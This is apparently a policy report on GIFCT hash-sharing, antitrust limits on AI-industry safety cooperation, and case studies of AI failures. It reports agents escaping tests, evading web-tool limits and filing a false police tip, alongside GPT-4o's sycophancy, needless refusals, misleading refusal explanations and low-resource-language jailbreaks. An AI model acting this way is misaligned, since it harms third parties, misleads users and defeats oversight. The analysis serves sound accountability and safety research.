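GIFCT answers this kind of criticism by saying that every member makes its own decision about each match. It also reports that the vast majority of members' feedback on hashes agrees with the labels and with the decision to include the item.

But members have given feedback on only about 2 per cent of hashes, or some 48,000. They chose which ones to comment on, so their agreement may not be typical of the rest. A much smaller random sample would be more informative. If independent reviewers checked 1,000 randomly chosen hashes and found 50 mistakes, the error rate for the whole database would very likely be between 4 and 6.5 per cent. Neither the feedback nor Meta's precision figures test whether the criteria themselves are sound.

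GIFCT has tried to get more feedback by holding workshops to encourage members to label hashes and comment on them, according to a summary of its 2023 report (GIFCT, 2024). The figure was low two years later, probably because moderators have little incentive to spend time correcting labels when the errors mostly affect other companies.

Whether members decide independently depends on what they do when they find a match. Suppose one member wrongly adds a news clip to the database, and users post it on 20 other platforms. If reviewers at each platform catch the mistake four times out of five, about four platforms will remove the clip, compared with all 20 if every platform deletes matches without review. GIFCT publishes the size and make-up of the database, but not how many matches members find, how many of those a person reviews or how many stay up. Evidence that members leave up a fair share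 of matches would support independence much better than the feedback does.

Review may not always be thorough. *Hash Databases, Due Diligence, and the Boundaries of Government Oversight* (Global Network Initiative, 2025) describes a discussion in which participants warned that small platforms have less capacity to check material that matches a shared signal. Large companies can skip the check too. After the Christchurch attack, YouTube suspended human review to remove copies of the video faster, and its chief product officer acknowledged that the company had also deleted news reports.

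Outsiders cannot settle the question, because only GIFCT and members that have signed an information-sharing agreement can use the database. In 2019 Just Security called for a continuing independent audit of error rates and access for approved researchers. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a public database would let propagandists test which edits escape detection, but that risk is not a reason to stop a few auditors from examining the hashes.

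Auditors would also have trouble checking hashes whose original files are gone. Members delete the files after a set period, partly to comply with privacy law, but they do not have to remove the hashes. Nobody can then tell what a remaining hash represents until someone uploads the file again. With so little feedback and no outside access, neither GIFCT nor its critics can show how many mistakes members make, though there may be very few.

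### What companies gain by pooling

Speed matters most after an attack, when people copy and alter the attacker's footage faster than any one company can find it. GIFCT's board can activate a procedure that lets members share hashes of this footage. The database has 90,772 hashes labelled for Christchurch and 119,764 for a killing in Udaipur, India, in 2022. Without pooling, each platform would have to find these versions itself. GIFCT responded to 14 attacks in 2025, but it enabled members to share hashes of the attacker's own footage after only two of them, in Finland and Russia.

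Douek notes that GIFCT received credit for stopping the livestream of an attack in Halle, Germany, from going viral in October 2019, but outsiders could not verify that either. The reasoning is still sound, because an attacker's own video is easy to identify and does most damage in the first hours. This argument applies most clearly to the roughly 13 per cent of hashes that GIFCT has linked to particular attacks. It is weaker for older material labelled as glorification, which a company usually has time to consider.

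Pooling gives small platforms a tool they could not afford to build. One man in Poland ran JustPaste.it, a site for sharing text and pictures that became popular with Islamic State's propagandists. He struggled to moderate Arabic and could have removed everything in the language. Joining GIFCT let him look for known propaganda instead. In this case, relying on larger companies' judgements probably protected far more Arabic speakers than it harmed.

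A platform that acts alone may also move the problem elsewhere. When Telegram removed Islamic State accounts, their users moved to an app called Riot, and when Riot removed them they moved to TamTam, which was less able to respond. One participant in the Global Network Initiative discussion thought that not sharing hashes and similar signals probably carries greater human rights risks than sharing them. Nobody has measured how the two risks compare, and the balance is likely to differ between a video of a murder and a poster praising a militant.

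### Reforms since 2021

*A Human Rights Assessment of the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism*, by the responsible-business consultancy BSR, made 47 recommendations in 2021. GIFCT commissioned and paid for the assessment, but BSR kept editorial control. The assessment covered GIFCT itself and not the actions of its members, so it did not examine how companies treat the matches they find.

One theme of the human rights impact assessment was a disproportionate focus on Islamist content, which Rasmussen (2021) accepted as GIFCT's director in *HRIA Response Letter*. GIFCT widened its taxonomy, partly to correct this bias. The change should make the database more even-handed, but it also means members can make the same mistake about a wider range of material. GIFCT also adopted a human rights policy and later opened its board to elected members. These changes only partly meet Douek's conditions.

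| Douek's condition | Position at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|
| Independent oversight | A committee of 18 government and civil society experts advises GIFCT |
| Auditable accuracy figures | GIFCT reports numbers of hashes and labels, but no error rate |
| One correction for all platforms | Members run their own appeals, and may remove a hash after another member's feedback |
| Shared power | Discord and Twitch won two board seats for 2026; Meta, Microsoft and YouTube hold three as founders |

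GIFCT members must publish transparency reports, let users appeal and commit publicly to respecting human rights. In 2025, three companies published their first transparency reports while working with GIFCT on these requirements. Pooling can therefore make a small company more accountable for its own decisions, even if the shared database remains closed.

GIFCT is also preparing to let members share signals other than hashes, which across the industry can include web addresses and usernames. In a review of Douek's essay for Jotwell, the legal scholar James Grimmelmann warned that platforms might start to want information about what their users do elsewhere online. Sharing a username by mistake could also do more harm than sharing a hash by mistake. The people whom Meta falsely accused of child exploitation in 2025 lost their accounts with one company, but a shared signal could make other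 companies suspect them too.

### Cooperation among AI developers

Anthropic joined GIFCT in 2025, but GIFCT does not list it among the services connected to the hash database. Those services mainly check material that users upload. A hash can help an AI company recognise a known propaganda image in an upload, but it is of little use against newly generated text. Membership also brings research, briefings and warnings about attacks, which are probably more useful to Anthropic than the hashes. Nothing GIFCT has published indicates that its taxonomy determines what Claude refuses.

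AI developers have a separate channel, the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up in 2023. In 2025 its members agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. If one developer finds a prompt that tricks its model into explaining how to make a nerve agent, another can test that prompt on its own model and choose its own fix. Developers can share this evidence and still keep different rules, which users and critics can continue to compare.

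Such exchanges could help to fill a gap in public reporting systems. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* describes how AI agents escaped from tests and broke into other companies' systems, including an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. California officials said this incident fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI notified the European authorities, but EU rules do not require an independent investigation. Developers could use a private exchange to warn each other, but the public would not learn from it what had gone wrong.

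Some developers want to go further and set standards together. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the three companies plan to launch a safety standards body by early 2027, without government oversight. Common standards could stop a company from gaining an advantage by skimping on safety. But, as Douek feared, they could also let the largest companies set terms for smaller rivals and for the public, which has no part in the decision.

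### The antitrust dispute

US antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, even those with a good purpose. On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI companies to slow development together so that safety work could keep up. The heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued in a federal court in California (Huamani, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, Associated Press, 2026). They allege that the companies made an illegal agreement that would reduce the value of paid subscriptions, and want to represent other subscribers nationwide.

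The plaintiffs object to a private agreement, not to a company slowing down by itself or to companies asking the government for regulation. Antitrust law generally allows rivals to reach the same decision separately, so the case may depend largely on whether the public statements amounted to an agreement or only showed that four executives held similar views. When several developers adopt similar safety rules, outsiders have the same difficulty telling whether they agreed to do so or decided separately.

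Amodei had asked the government for a "narrow waiver" for certain safety conversations. OpenAI's Sam Altman replied that companies need not wait for an exemption to start work. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* later reported that AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption to allow a coordinated slowdown. The term "moat-digging" implies that the companies want protection from competitors. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) likewise calls the request a ruse, and proposes a way to hold safety talks without an exemption.

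Most of the experts consulted for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal antitrust exemption for companies that work together on safety, but many wanted guidance from the Department of Justice or the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). For example, companies could describe a planned safety project to the department and ask whether it would object. One expert recalled a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications". At least one other was open to an exemption, fearing a slippery slope if companies coordinated without clear limits. The Chamber, a business lobby, did not name the experts it quoted or count their answers, so *AI & Antitrust* is better evidence of the range of arguments than of the balance of professional opinion.

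Another expert on the panel cited a 1978 Supreme Court case about the National Society of Professional Engineers. The society had forbidden members to compete on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public, and the court rejected that defence. By this reasoning, AI companies could not justify suppressing competition by showing that the public would be safer. They could still argue that a project, such as sharing test methods, leaves competition intact or improves it.

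Guidance may be slow to come. The government is still revising its general guidelines on cooperation between competitors, which date from 2000. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that FTC chair Andrew Ferguson doubts the companies' sincerity.

The lawsuit is about the pace of development, so it may not settle whether developers can agree on what their models should refuse. An agreement about biological weapons would be easier to defend than one about medical or political questions. An antitrust court could strike down an agreement on medical or political questions for restricting competition. But if each developer then adopted the same mistaken rule on its own, antitrust law would probably offer customers no remedy.

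## What have AI developers' own rules and tests missed?

Most mistakes that AI developers have acknowledged arose within individual companies, without any agreement between rivals. OpenAI released a model that flattered its users, Meta approved rules that put children at risk, and Anthropic's models interfered with other people's websites. Outside researchers have also found weaknesses that several developers share.

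### The ChatGPT update that flattered its users

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning that it gave pleasing answers even when they were less honest or useful. It praised poor ideas, fuelled anger and encouraged people to act on impulse. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) recounts a conversation in which ChatGPT congratulated a user who had stopped taking medication and reported hearing radio signals through the walls.

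OpenAI's Model Spec already had a sound rule against sycophancy, and the fault lay in training and testing. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company trains models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

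In its early assessment, OpenAI believed that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial separately, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It did not measure how much each change contributed. To illustrate, suppose an honest answer scores 9 out of 10 for quality and 5 for user approval, while a flattering one scores 6 and 9. If quality counts for 80 per cent of the reward, the honest answer gets the higher reward, 8.2 against 6.6. If quality and approval count equally, the flattering answer does, with 7.5 against 7.

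The company had four main ways to catch the problem before release.

| Check | What it showed |
|---|---|
| Fixed test questions on maths, coding, chat and personality | Results generally looked good |
| A/B test, in which a small group of users tried the new version | Users seemed to like it |
| Safety tests, mostly for harm by malicious users, plus topics such as suicide and health | They did not measure sycophancy |
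| Hands-on testing by experienced staff | Some felt that the model was slightly off |

The A/B test was a poor check for flattery because it relied on much the same evidence as the new reward signal. OpenAI had trained the model to win users' approval and then took their approval as a sign that the training had worked, so users who enjoy flattery would give good ratings both times.

OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance on chatbots, but none of that research had become part of the release process. The hands-on testers did not name sycophancy as a concern, and some were more worried about the model's tone and style. Managers had to weigh good test results against a vague sense of unease, and they chose to release the update, a decision OpenAI later called "the wrong call".

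OpenAI therefore mostly missed the error, although some of its staff had come close to identifying it. Users exposed it within days. The company monitored their reactions over the weekend and, late on Sunday 27 April, changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

Meta took about four and a half years to correct its rule on "shaheed". OpenAI's flattery problem was much easier to see, since about 500 million people used ChatGPT each week and anyone could post a screenshot of an absurd compliment. The company also had an older version ready to restore. Centralisation spread the fault to everyone in two days, but it also let OpenAI fix it almost as quickly. Subtler flattery, or flattery that affected only people in distress, might have lasted much longer.

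OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before releasing models and to let behaviour problems block a release even when user ratings are good. Three months later, the Georgetown brief, by four former US government technologists, noted that OpenAI had not published the technical details of its fixes or arranged for anyone independent to verify them.

The brief also points to thin staffing and haste, citing reports that nearly half of OpenAI's researchers on the safety of highly capable AI left in 2024 and that the company cut the time and resources for safety testing shortly before the update. More time might have helped, but OpenAI's account suggests that the company also gave too little weight to the warning it had.

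### Meta's chatbot rules and children

Meta's written rules were themselves bad, whereas in the GPT-4o case a model departed from a good rule. On 14 August 2025 Reuters published an investigation of "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", an internal Meta document that set out what staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training the company's chatbots. The standards allowed a chatbot to hold romantic or sensual conversations with a child and to describe a child as attractive, but not to describe a child under 13 as sexually desirable. They also allowed false medical information and, in some circumstances, arguments that demeaned people because of their race.

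According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved it. Several departments therefore had a chance to object, but all the approvers worked for the same company, and a lawyer and an engineer who read the same draft may each assume that someone else has checked the section on children. The standards ran to more than 200 pages, so few of the approvers may have read every example.

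Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. It said the passages on children were mistaken and contradicted its policies, and that it had removed them after Reuters asked about them earlier that month. It also admitted enforcing its ban on such conversations inconsistently. Meta had not changed some of the other passages Reuters had raised, and it declined to release the revised text. At the end of August, it told TechCrunch that it was training its chatbots not to discuss romance, self-harm, suicide or eating disorders with teenagers.

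Tests based on these standards would have found no violation when a chatbot replied romantically to a child. The same circular check hid errors in Meta's moderation of posts, but here an outsider could recognise the mistake from one sentence of the guidance. Parents could not read that sentence because the standards were internal.

Meta could see this error and did not fix it, so it was a blind spot only briefly, if at all. The people who approved the standards had the wording in front of them, and in April 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* had reported that Meta's chatbots would engage in sexual role play with accounts registered to minors. The error probably persisted more because of secrecy and commercial incentives than because of centralisation, since engaging characters keep people on the service. A wider group of rule-writers might still have helped, because a teacher or child-protection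 worker would probably have objected at once.

### Claude's actions on other people's websites

Some errors leave a complete record that nobody reads. In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, Anthropic decided to check whether Claude had done anything similar. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet and found three in which it had got out of the test environment.

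That search was incomplete. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company relied on AI agents to find the relevant transcripts (records of what a model does in each run), and that the agents missed a set. Staff found the set in August while preparing transcripts for METR, and it contained a fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The company found no other break-ins as serious as these four.

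One outside partner had built all four tests involved, which were supposed to measure how dangerous Claude could be in a cyberattack. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had connected it to real systems, exposing real companies to an attack. Relying on one partner's tests concentrated the risk, just as relying on one rulebook does.

Anthropic then looked for milder cases, including tests in which it had deliberately given Claude internet access. Its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes four kinds of behaviour. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its own web tool. Some of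 the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies.

Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) describes the best-documented case. On 18 July, a model called Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page was on a Philadelphia police site that collects information about unsolved murders, and Claude submitted the form there as though it might know something about a killing. The police learned of this only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later. They then found the tip in the site's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that it had never reached investigators.

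Anthropic says the cases had minimal real-world impact. That is plausible for the police tip, although the website's spam filter, not a check at Anthropic, prevented any harm. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, points out that the company did not publish how many incidents it found, how many transcripts it reviewed or how often Claude behaved this way. Without those figures, outsiders can't tell whether the four kinds of behaviour were rare or regular. The company is still searching and plans to report new cases.

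Anthropic calls most of this behaviour "persistence", meaning that Claude works around obstacles instead of stopping when it can't complete a task as given. Ordinary tests can easily miss this because they reward completed tasks. If a test checks only whether Claude filled in and submitted a form, a false police tip passes. Chan found a similar gap in OpenAI's report on its coding model. According to the Ukrainian journalist Dmytro Sizov (2026), Anthropic has acknowledged that its alignment training is not yet sufficient for skills such as web search and computer use.

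No one had noticed these errors. The police could not complain about a tip they had never seen, and the only people able to read the transcripts had not looked. The cause seems to have been inadequate monitoring rather than disagreement about a rule, since hardly anyone thinks an AI model should invent evidence in a murder case. Centralisation mattered mainly because Anthropic held all the records. The search began only after a rival's disclosure, so having more than one developer was useful even though they made similar mistakes.

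Anthropic has switched off live internet access in its internal evaluations until it is confident in its monitoring. *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published by Anthropic, describes a classifier that monitors for a model trying to escape a test or unexpectedly reaching the internet. It blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Rijo says the new tools blocked every case in the October report. This is encouraging, but Anthropic already knew about those cases. Tests without live internet access are also less realistic, so they may reveal fewer of the problems customers will meet when Claude works on real websites.

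### Which governments will AI models criticise?

A bias spread over thousands of reasonable-looking refusals is harder for a developer to find than a break-in, because the developer knows roughly what a break-in looks like and can search its transcripts for one. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) looked for such a bias by asking LLMs the same questions about different countries.

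In March 2026 the Board tested ten models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. It chose five places that actively enforce laws against criticising the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that have no such laws or do not enforce them (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States). For each place it named four targets, such as the head of state and the government as a whole. It used seven prompts and repeated every combination five times. Technical failures reduced the planned 14,000 answers to 13,524.

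The main result came from two of the seven prompts, one asking for a protest flyer criticising the target and the other for a satirical limerick. The models refused 34 per cent of these requests when they concerned restrictive places and 14 per cent when they concerned permissive ones. The think tank AEI put the figure for China at 45 per cent. On the other five prompts, refusal rates did not differ significantly between the two groups. Models declined 41 per cent of requests for a political opinion about either group of countries, and more than 90 per cent of requests to justify or joke about violence.

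The average conceals large differences between models.

| Model | Refusals, permissive places | Refusals, restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 Fast (xAI) | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash (Google) | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | 23% | 24% |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 0% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 1% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | 16% | 59% |

Google's two models behaved quite differently, which would be unlikely if the cause were a company-wide rule against criticising certain governments. The gap in Gemini 3 Pro may instead have come from its training data or from the way Google trained it to be cautious. The table also shows that only some of the models had the fault. A user whom Claude refused could have got the flyer from Grok, and a developer could have noticed the problem by comparing its model with a rival's.

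Models often gave misleading reasons for refusing. Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined all five requests for a flyer against Xi Jinping but produced all five against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles. Yet when it refused to criticise Turkey's president, it claimed to apply the same restriction to every political figure in any country. Gemini 3 Pro cited Thailand's law against insulting the monarchy, although the request came from Australia. The Board stresses that a model's explanation of its own behaviour is not reliable evidence of the cause. A user who believes the explanation may complain about a rule that does not exist.

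The Board could not determine why the models behaved this way. They may have learned caution from their training data, or human raters may have preferred cautious answers about dangerous places. Some developers may have deliberately restricted their models. DeepSeek-V3, made by a Chinese company, gave a favourable opinion of China's authorities in all 60 answers to the opinion questions about them, which could well be a deliberate choice rather than a blind spot.

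A more sympathetic explanation is that the models' responses may have reflected the risk to the user. The flyer prompt placed the protest in the country concerned, so it could reasonably be inferred that the user was in Bangkok or Riyadh and might go to prison. When models advised against protesting in restrictive places, 57 per cent of their explanations mentioned risk, compared with 12 per cent for permissive places. The Board worries that people in Brisbane will get less help with a demonstration about events in China, but it did not test a request for a protest in Brisbane. The limerick is better evidence because it involves no demonstration. Models refused fewer limericks than flyers overall.

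Ten places are also a small sample. The Board estimated that being in the restrictive group multiplied the odds of a refusal by 8.6, with a plausible range from about 3 to 27. The two groups differ in more than their laws, and the laws do not explain all the refusals. Taiwan strongly protects speech, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 47.5 per cent of requests to criticise its authorities, compared with 7.5 per cent for the other four permissive places, perhaps because Claude had learned to treat the whole subject of Taiwan as delicate.

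The Board used only English prompts, turned off the cloud providers' extra safety filters and told the models to follow instructions exactly, so people using an ordinary chatbot could get more refusals or fewer. The test also covered models that their developers have since replaced. The test is strong evidence that some models treated governments unequally in March 2026, but weak evidence of how often users encounter this.

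The unequal treatment conflicts with international human rights law and, in Claude's case, with Anthropic's aim of making the model politically even-handed. Users were unlikely to notice it, because someone who wants a flyer about Saudi Arabia has no reason to request another about Japan for comparison. It is unknown whether the developers had noticed it earlier, but they have known since July 2026, when the Board published its results and, as Fortune (2026) reported, the Associated Press asked several of them to respond. If the gap remains in later models, it will be a known error that the developers have not fixed.

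### Refusals in languages other than English

Developers train and test their models' refusals largely in English, so a model may refuse a dangerous request in English but answer it in another language. In *LSR*, Faruna (2026) tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash for this with 14 requests about violence and poisons in each of four West African languages. Faruna matched each one with an English request that had the same harmful purpose.

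| Language | Approximate refusal rate |
|---|---|
| English | 90% |
| Yoruba | 55% |
| Igbo | 50% |
| Hausa | 40% |
| Igala | 35% |

The order broadly matches how much training text is available in each language. Yoruba has the largest online presence of the four African languages. Igala, which has about two million speakers, hardly appears in the datasets that language researchers use.

But 14 requests is a small sample. If Gemini refused 13 in English and five in Igala, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but chance is harder to rule out if it refused eight in Yoruba. Faruna also proposes measuring how much refusal behaviour disappears in another language as one minus the ratio of the two refusal rates. For Igala this is 1 − 35/90, or 0.61, but the paper lists 0.55, which is the difference between the two rates.

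A more serious weakness in the design is that the English requests were blunt, whereas the African-language versions presented the same purpose as history, folklore or fiction. People have long used such framing to get around refusals in English, so some of the gap may come from the framing rather than the language. Faruna reports that the model also refused most framed requests in English, but gives no separate figures. A fairer experiment would use blunt and framed versions of every request in every language.

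The scoring may also exaggerate the gap. Faruna's software looked for English phrases such as "I cannot", so it could count a refusal in fluent Hausa as compliance. It also counted any answer under 20 words as a refusal, which could have the opposite effect. The exact percentages therefore deserve little confidence, but neither problem explains the four harmful answers that Faruna documents, one in each language.

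Larger studies support the general finding. In 2023 Zheng-Xin Yong and two colleagues at Brown University put 520 harmful requests to GPT-4. Fewer than 1 per cent succeeded in English, but 79 per cent succeeded in at least one of several languages with little training data. An attacker would have to keep trying new languages to match that rate, and GPT-4 is now obsolete. In a 2025 exercise led by Singapore's AI safety institute, testers from several countries put more than 6,000 newly translated prompts to two open-weight models in ten languages, including Swahili and Telugu. The safeguards varied in strength by language and type of harm, and AI judges sometimes disagreed with human reviewers about the answers.

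That last result is a problem for developers because a company that wants to test its model cheaply in Igala will probably translate its English tests by machine and ask another AI model to grade the answers. If both models understand Igala poorly, the test may miss errors. A few fluent speakers could check a sample, much as the *AfriGuard* project did with its safety data.

Researchers have published on language gaps for years, so developers can't plausibly claim to be unaware of the general weakness, which they have only partly repaired. A particular failure in Igala may still be unnoticed, because a person who gets a dangerous answer has no reason to report it. Users do know when they have been wrongly refused, but few developers offer a complaint procedure that would bring these refusals to anyone who reads the language.

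Commercial incentives and a shortage of data explain much of this gap. A model made in Lagos might handle Yoruba better, but a small developer could also have less money for safety work. Centralisation makes the gap matter more, because one company's unfinished training affects every service in the region that builds on its model.

### What safety frameworks leave out

The twelve safety frameworks that METR compared set out when a model would be too dangerous to release without stronger safeguards. They focus on severe risks such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and AI that speeds up its own development. Many of the harms seen after release are of other kinds.

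The AI Incident Database, which collects reports of harm from AI, lists allegations that several language models endorsed suicide to a user in distress, and that at least 10,000 chatbots promoted eating disorders or self-harm, or sexualised minors. The Georgetown brief summarises a *New York Times* investigation of users whose delusions ChatGPT had encouraged. One of them, a man diagnosed with bipolar disorder and schizophrenia, died after charging at police officers with a knife. These reports do not show how often such harm occurs. They also do not show whether the chatbot caused it, because people who are already unwell may use chatbots more.

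Developers sometimes exclude such harms explicitly. OpenAI dropped "mass manipulation" from its framework on 15 April 2025, ten days before it finished releasing the flattering version of GPT-4o. The removal probably made little difference, since a test for large-scale propaganda would not necessarily have detected excessive praise. In a 2025 report on the risk that its models might sabotage human efforts, Anthropic excluded sycophancy from its analysis. That was reasonable for a report on sabotage, but it means the report is not a full account of the models' safety.

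There is a good argument for keeping the frameworks narrow. Nobody can withdraw a biological weapon the way a company can withdraw, within days, a model that flatters its users. If frameworks covered every kind of harm, the staff responsible for the worst ones might spend their time on trivial complaints. But a framework often determines which tests can stop a release. In 2025, OpenAI used its tests for deception and false statements mostly to track progress, and they did not directly block a launch. A harm outside the framework could therefore be well known to researchers and still not affect the decision to release.

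The frameworks have also missed problems within their scope. Cyberattacks are a central concern of most of them, and Claude's four break-ins happened during tests of that danger. Anthropic intended to measure what Claude could do on a simulated network but had not made sure that the network was one.

| Case | Covered by severe-risk frameworks? | Why the error lasted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's flattery | No | Unnoticed by the tests, and managers discounted testers' unease |
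| Meta's chatbot standards | No | Visible to the staff who approved them, but unrepaired until Reuters asked |
| Claude's actions on websites | Partly | Unnoticed, because Anthropic had not searched the transcripts |
| Uneven criticism of governments | No | Unnoticed by users; nobody outside knows what the developers knew |
| Weaker refusals in some languages | Partly | Known in general, with particular failures unnoticed or unheard |

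Severe-risk frameworks only partly cover the language gap. They apply to requests about biological weapons in any language, but usually not to requests about ordinary poisons. Even for biological weapons, a framework protects people only if the developer tests its models in the languages someone might use to ask.

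## Can outside testing and audits find what rule-setters missed?

The Oversight Board put the same requests to ten models and found that some treated governments unequally. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, made a similar comparison on a much larger scale to look for faults in the text of a model specification. If models trained on the same text handle a request in very different ways, the text may be unclear on that point or contradict itself.

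### Using disagreement to find faults in a specification

The researchers, three of whom were at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme, started with 3,307 values that Claude had expressed in real conversations. They drew 150,000 random pairs and had AI models write requests that nobody could answer without favouring one value over the other. In some versions the user had already taken a side, which made the request harder to handle. One such user wanted a paragraph without caveats assuring a company's board that moving to the cloud would halve its IT costs. This process produced more than 300,000 varied scenarios.

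Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered each request. Claude 4 Opus then wrote a scale of possible answers, from 0 (strongly opposes a value) to 6 (strongly favours it), and used it to score each model's answer. Zhang and colleagues measured disagreement by the standard deviation of the scores, which shows how widely they spread around their average. They calculated this for both values in a pair, kept the larger figure, and counted 1.5 or more as high disagreement. Scores of 1, 1, 3, 5 and 5, for example, have a standard deviation of about 1.8. Most of the models disagreed on more than 70,000 scenarios.

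Disagreement between models does not show that a rule is at fault, so the researchers checked the answers of five OpenAI models against the company's Model Spec, then the only detailed specification available to the public. Three AI judges, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, read the whole Spec and assessed each answer. An answer failed if most of the judges thought it broke the Spec or could not tell whether it did. All five models failed in 9.7 per cent of the scenarios on which they disagreed most, compared with 0.7 per cent of those on which they disagreed least.

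When five models give very different answers and all of them break the rules, the rules may contradict each other, leaving no answer that could satisfy them all. Zhang and colleagues found such contradictions when they read individual cases. For example, the Spec required models to assume that users meant well, but also restricted help that could do harm. If a researcher asked for information with both legitimate and dangerous uses, a model could break one principle by helping and the other by refusing.

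The high-disagreement scenarios may have been harder, but the five models failed together more often than they would have if that difficulty had affected each one separately. In one sample of these scenarios, at least one model failed 82 per cent of the time. If the models had failed independently and equally often, each would have had a failure rate of about 29 per cent, and all five would have failed together in 0.2 per cent of scenarios. They did so in 5.1 per cent. The Spec, similar training or overly strict judges could have caused these shared failures.

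The three judges agreed only moderately (kappa 0.42). Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48 per cent of the answers, and the other two flagged about 36 per cent. If a flag from any one judge had been enough to fail an answer, all five models would have failed in 49.4 per cent of the high-disagreement scenarios instead of 9.7 per cent. The increase in failures from low- to high-disagreement scenarios is therefore better evidence than either percentage.

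These disagreements between judges can help a rule-writer. A parent asked for a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change. One judge accepted the model's curriculum because it contained nothing false, while another thought that leaving out the two subjects made it inaccurate. OpenAI could settle the question by adding an example to the Spec.

### Errors on which the models agree

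All five OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, so comparing their answers would not have revealed a problem. Checking the answers against the Spec caught the refusal, because the Spec required models to present any side of a debate on request. The essay's thesis is false, and many people would prefer the refusal to the rule. But if the Spec had contained a mistaken ban and all the models had followed it, neither check would have revealed the mistake.

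A bad rule can also be clear, as Meta's rule on "shaheed" was. Models trained on it would probably have followed it and agreed with each other. Stress-testing would have been more likely to flag a fairer rule with exceptions for news and condemnation, since exceptions need interpretation. A company that rewrote its rules only to reduce disagreement could make them cruder.

The method is better at finding over-enforcement than under-enforcement. The models that wrote the scenarios refused to produce many of the dangerous ones, so the collection has few real requests for biological or chemical weapons. But it exposed several needless refusals. A filter on Claude 4 Opus blocked a request for a study plan in synthetic biology. Some larger models refused to write code using the "unsafe" feature of the Rust programming language, an ordinary tool despite its name, while smaller models wrote it.

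Anyone who can pay for the queries can run such a test without the company's permission. Checking compliance also requires a published specification, which most developers still lack. The test covers only how a model answers questions, so outsiders learn nothing about how the company decided to release it.

### How much auditors should see

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that auditors examine a developer's whole organisation, including its security, its internal use of AI and how it makes safety decisions. It argues that looking at one component can mislead, because risk comes from the way software, hardware and management work together. The break-ins during Claude's cybersecurity tests are an example, since testing Claude alone would not have shown that the supposedly closed environment was connected to the internet.

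The proposal has four AI Assurance Levels, which tell readers how much confidence to place in an audit.

| Level | What the auditors can do | Recommended use |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Judge particular systems, relying heavily on what the company provides | Starting point for all frontier developers |
| 2 | See more private information, rely less on the company's word and assess company-wide risks | Near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
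| 3 | Take still less for granted and examine more of the company's systems and processes | Not yet feasible |
| 4 | Rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

Brundage and colleagues regard level 1 as the best current practice. Higher levels could require access to a model's internal workings, training methods and use of computing power, as well as to management records and staff. To protect secrets, a few auditors could read the most sensitive documents at the company's offices under a confidentiality agreement, or an AI model could summarise the documents. Since developers change their systems constantly, an audit's conclusions should lapse when the facts behind them no longer hold.

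METR's (2026) preliminary assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1, an example of current practice, relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR also had ten business days to run a small number of its own tests. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company began giving a METR team "employee-like access" in October.

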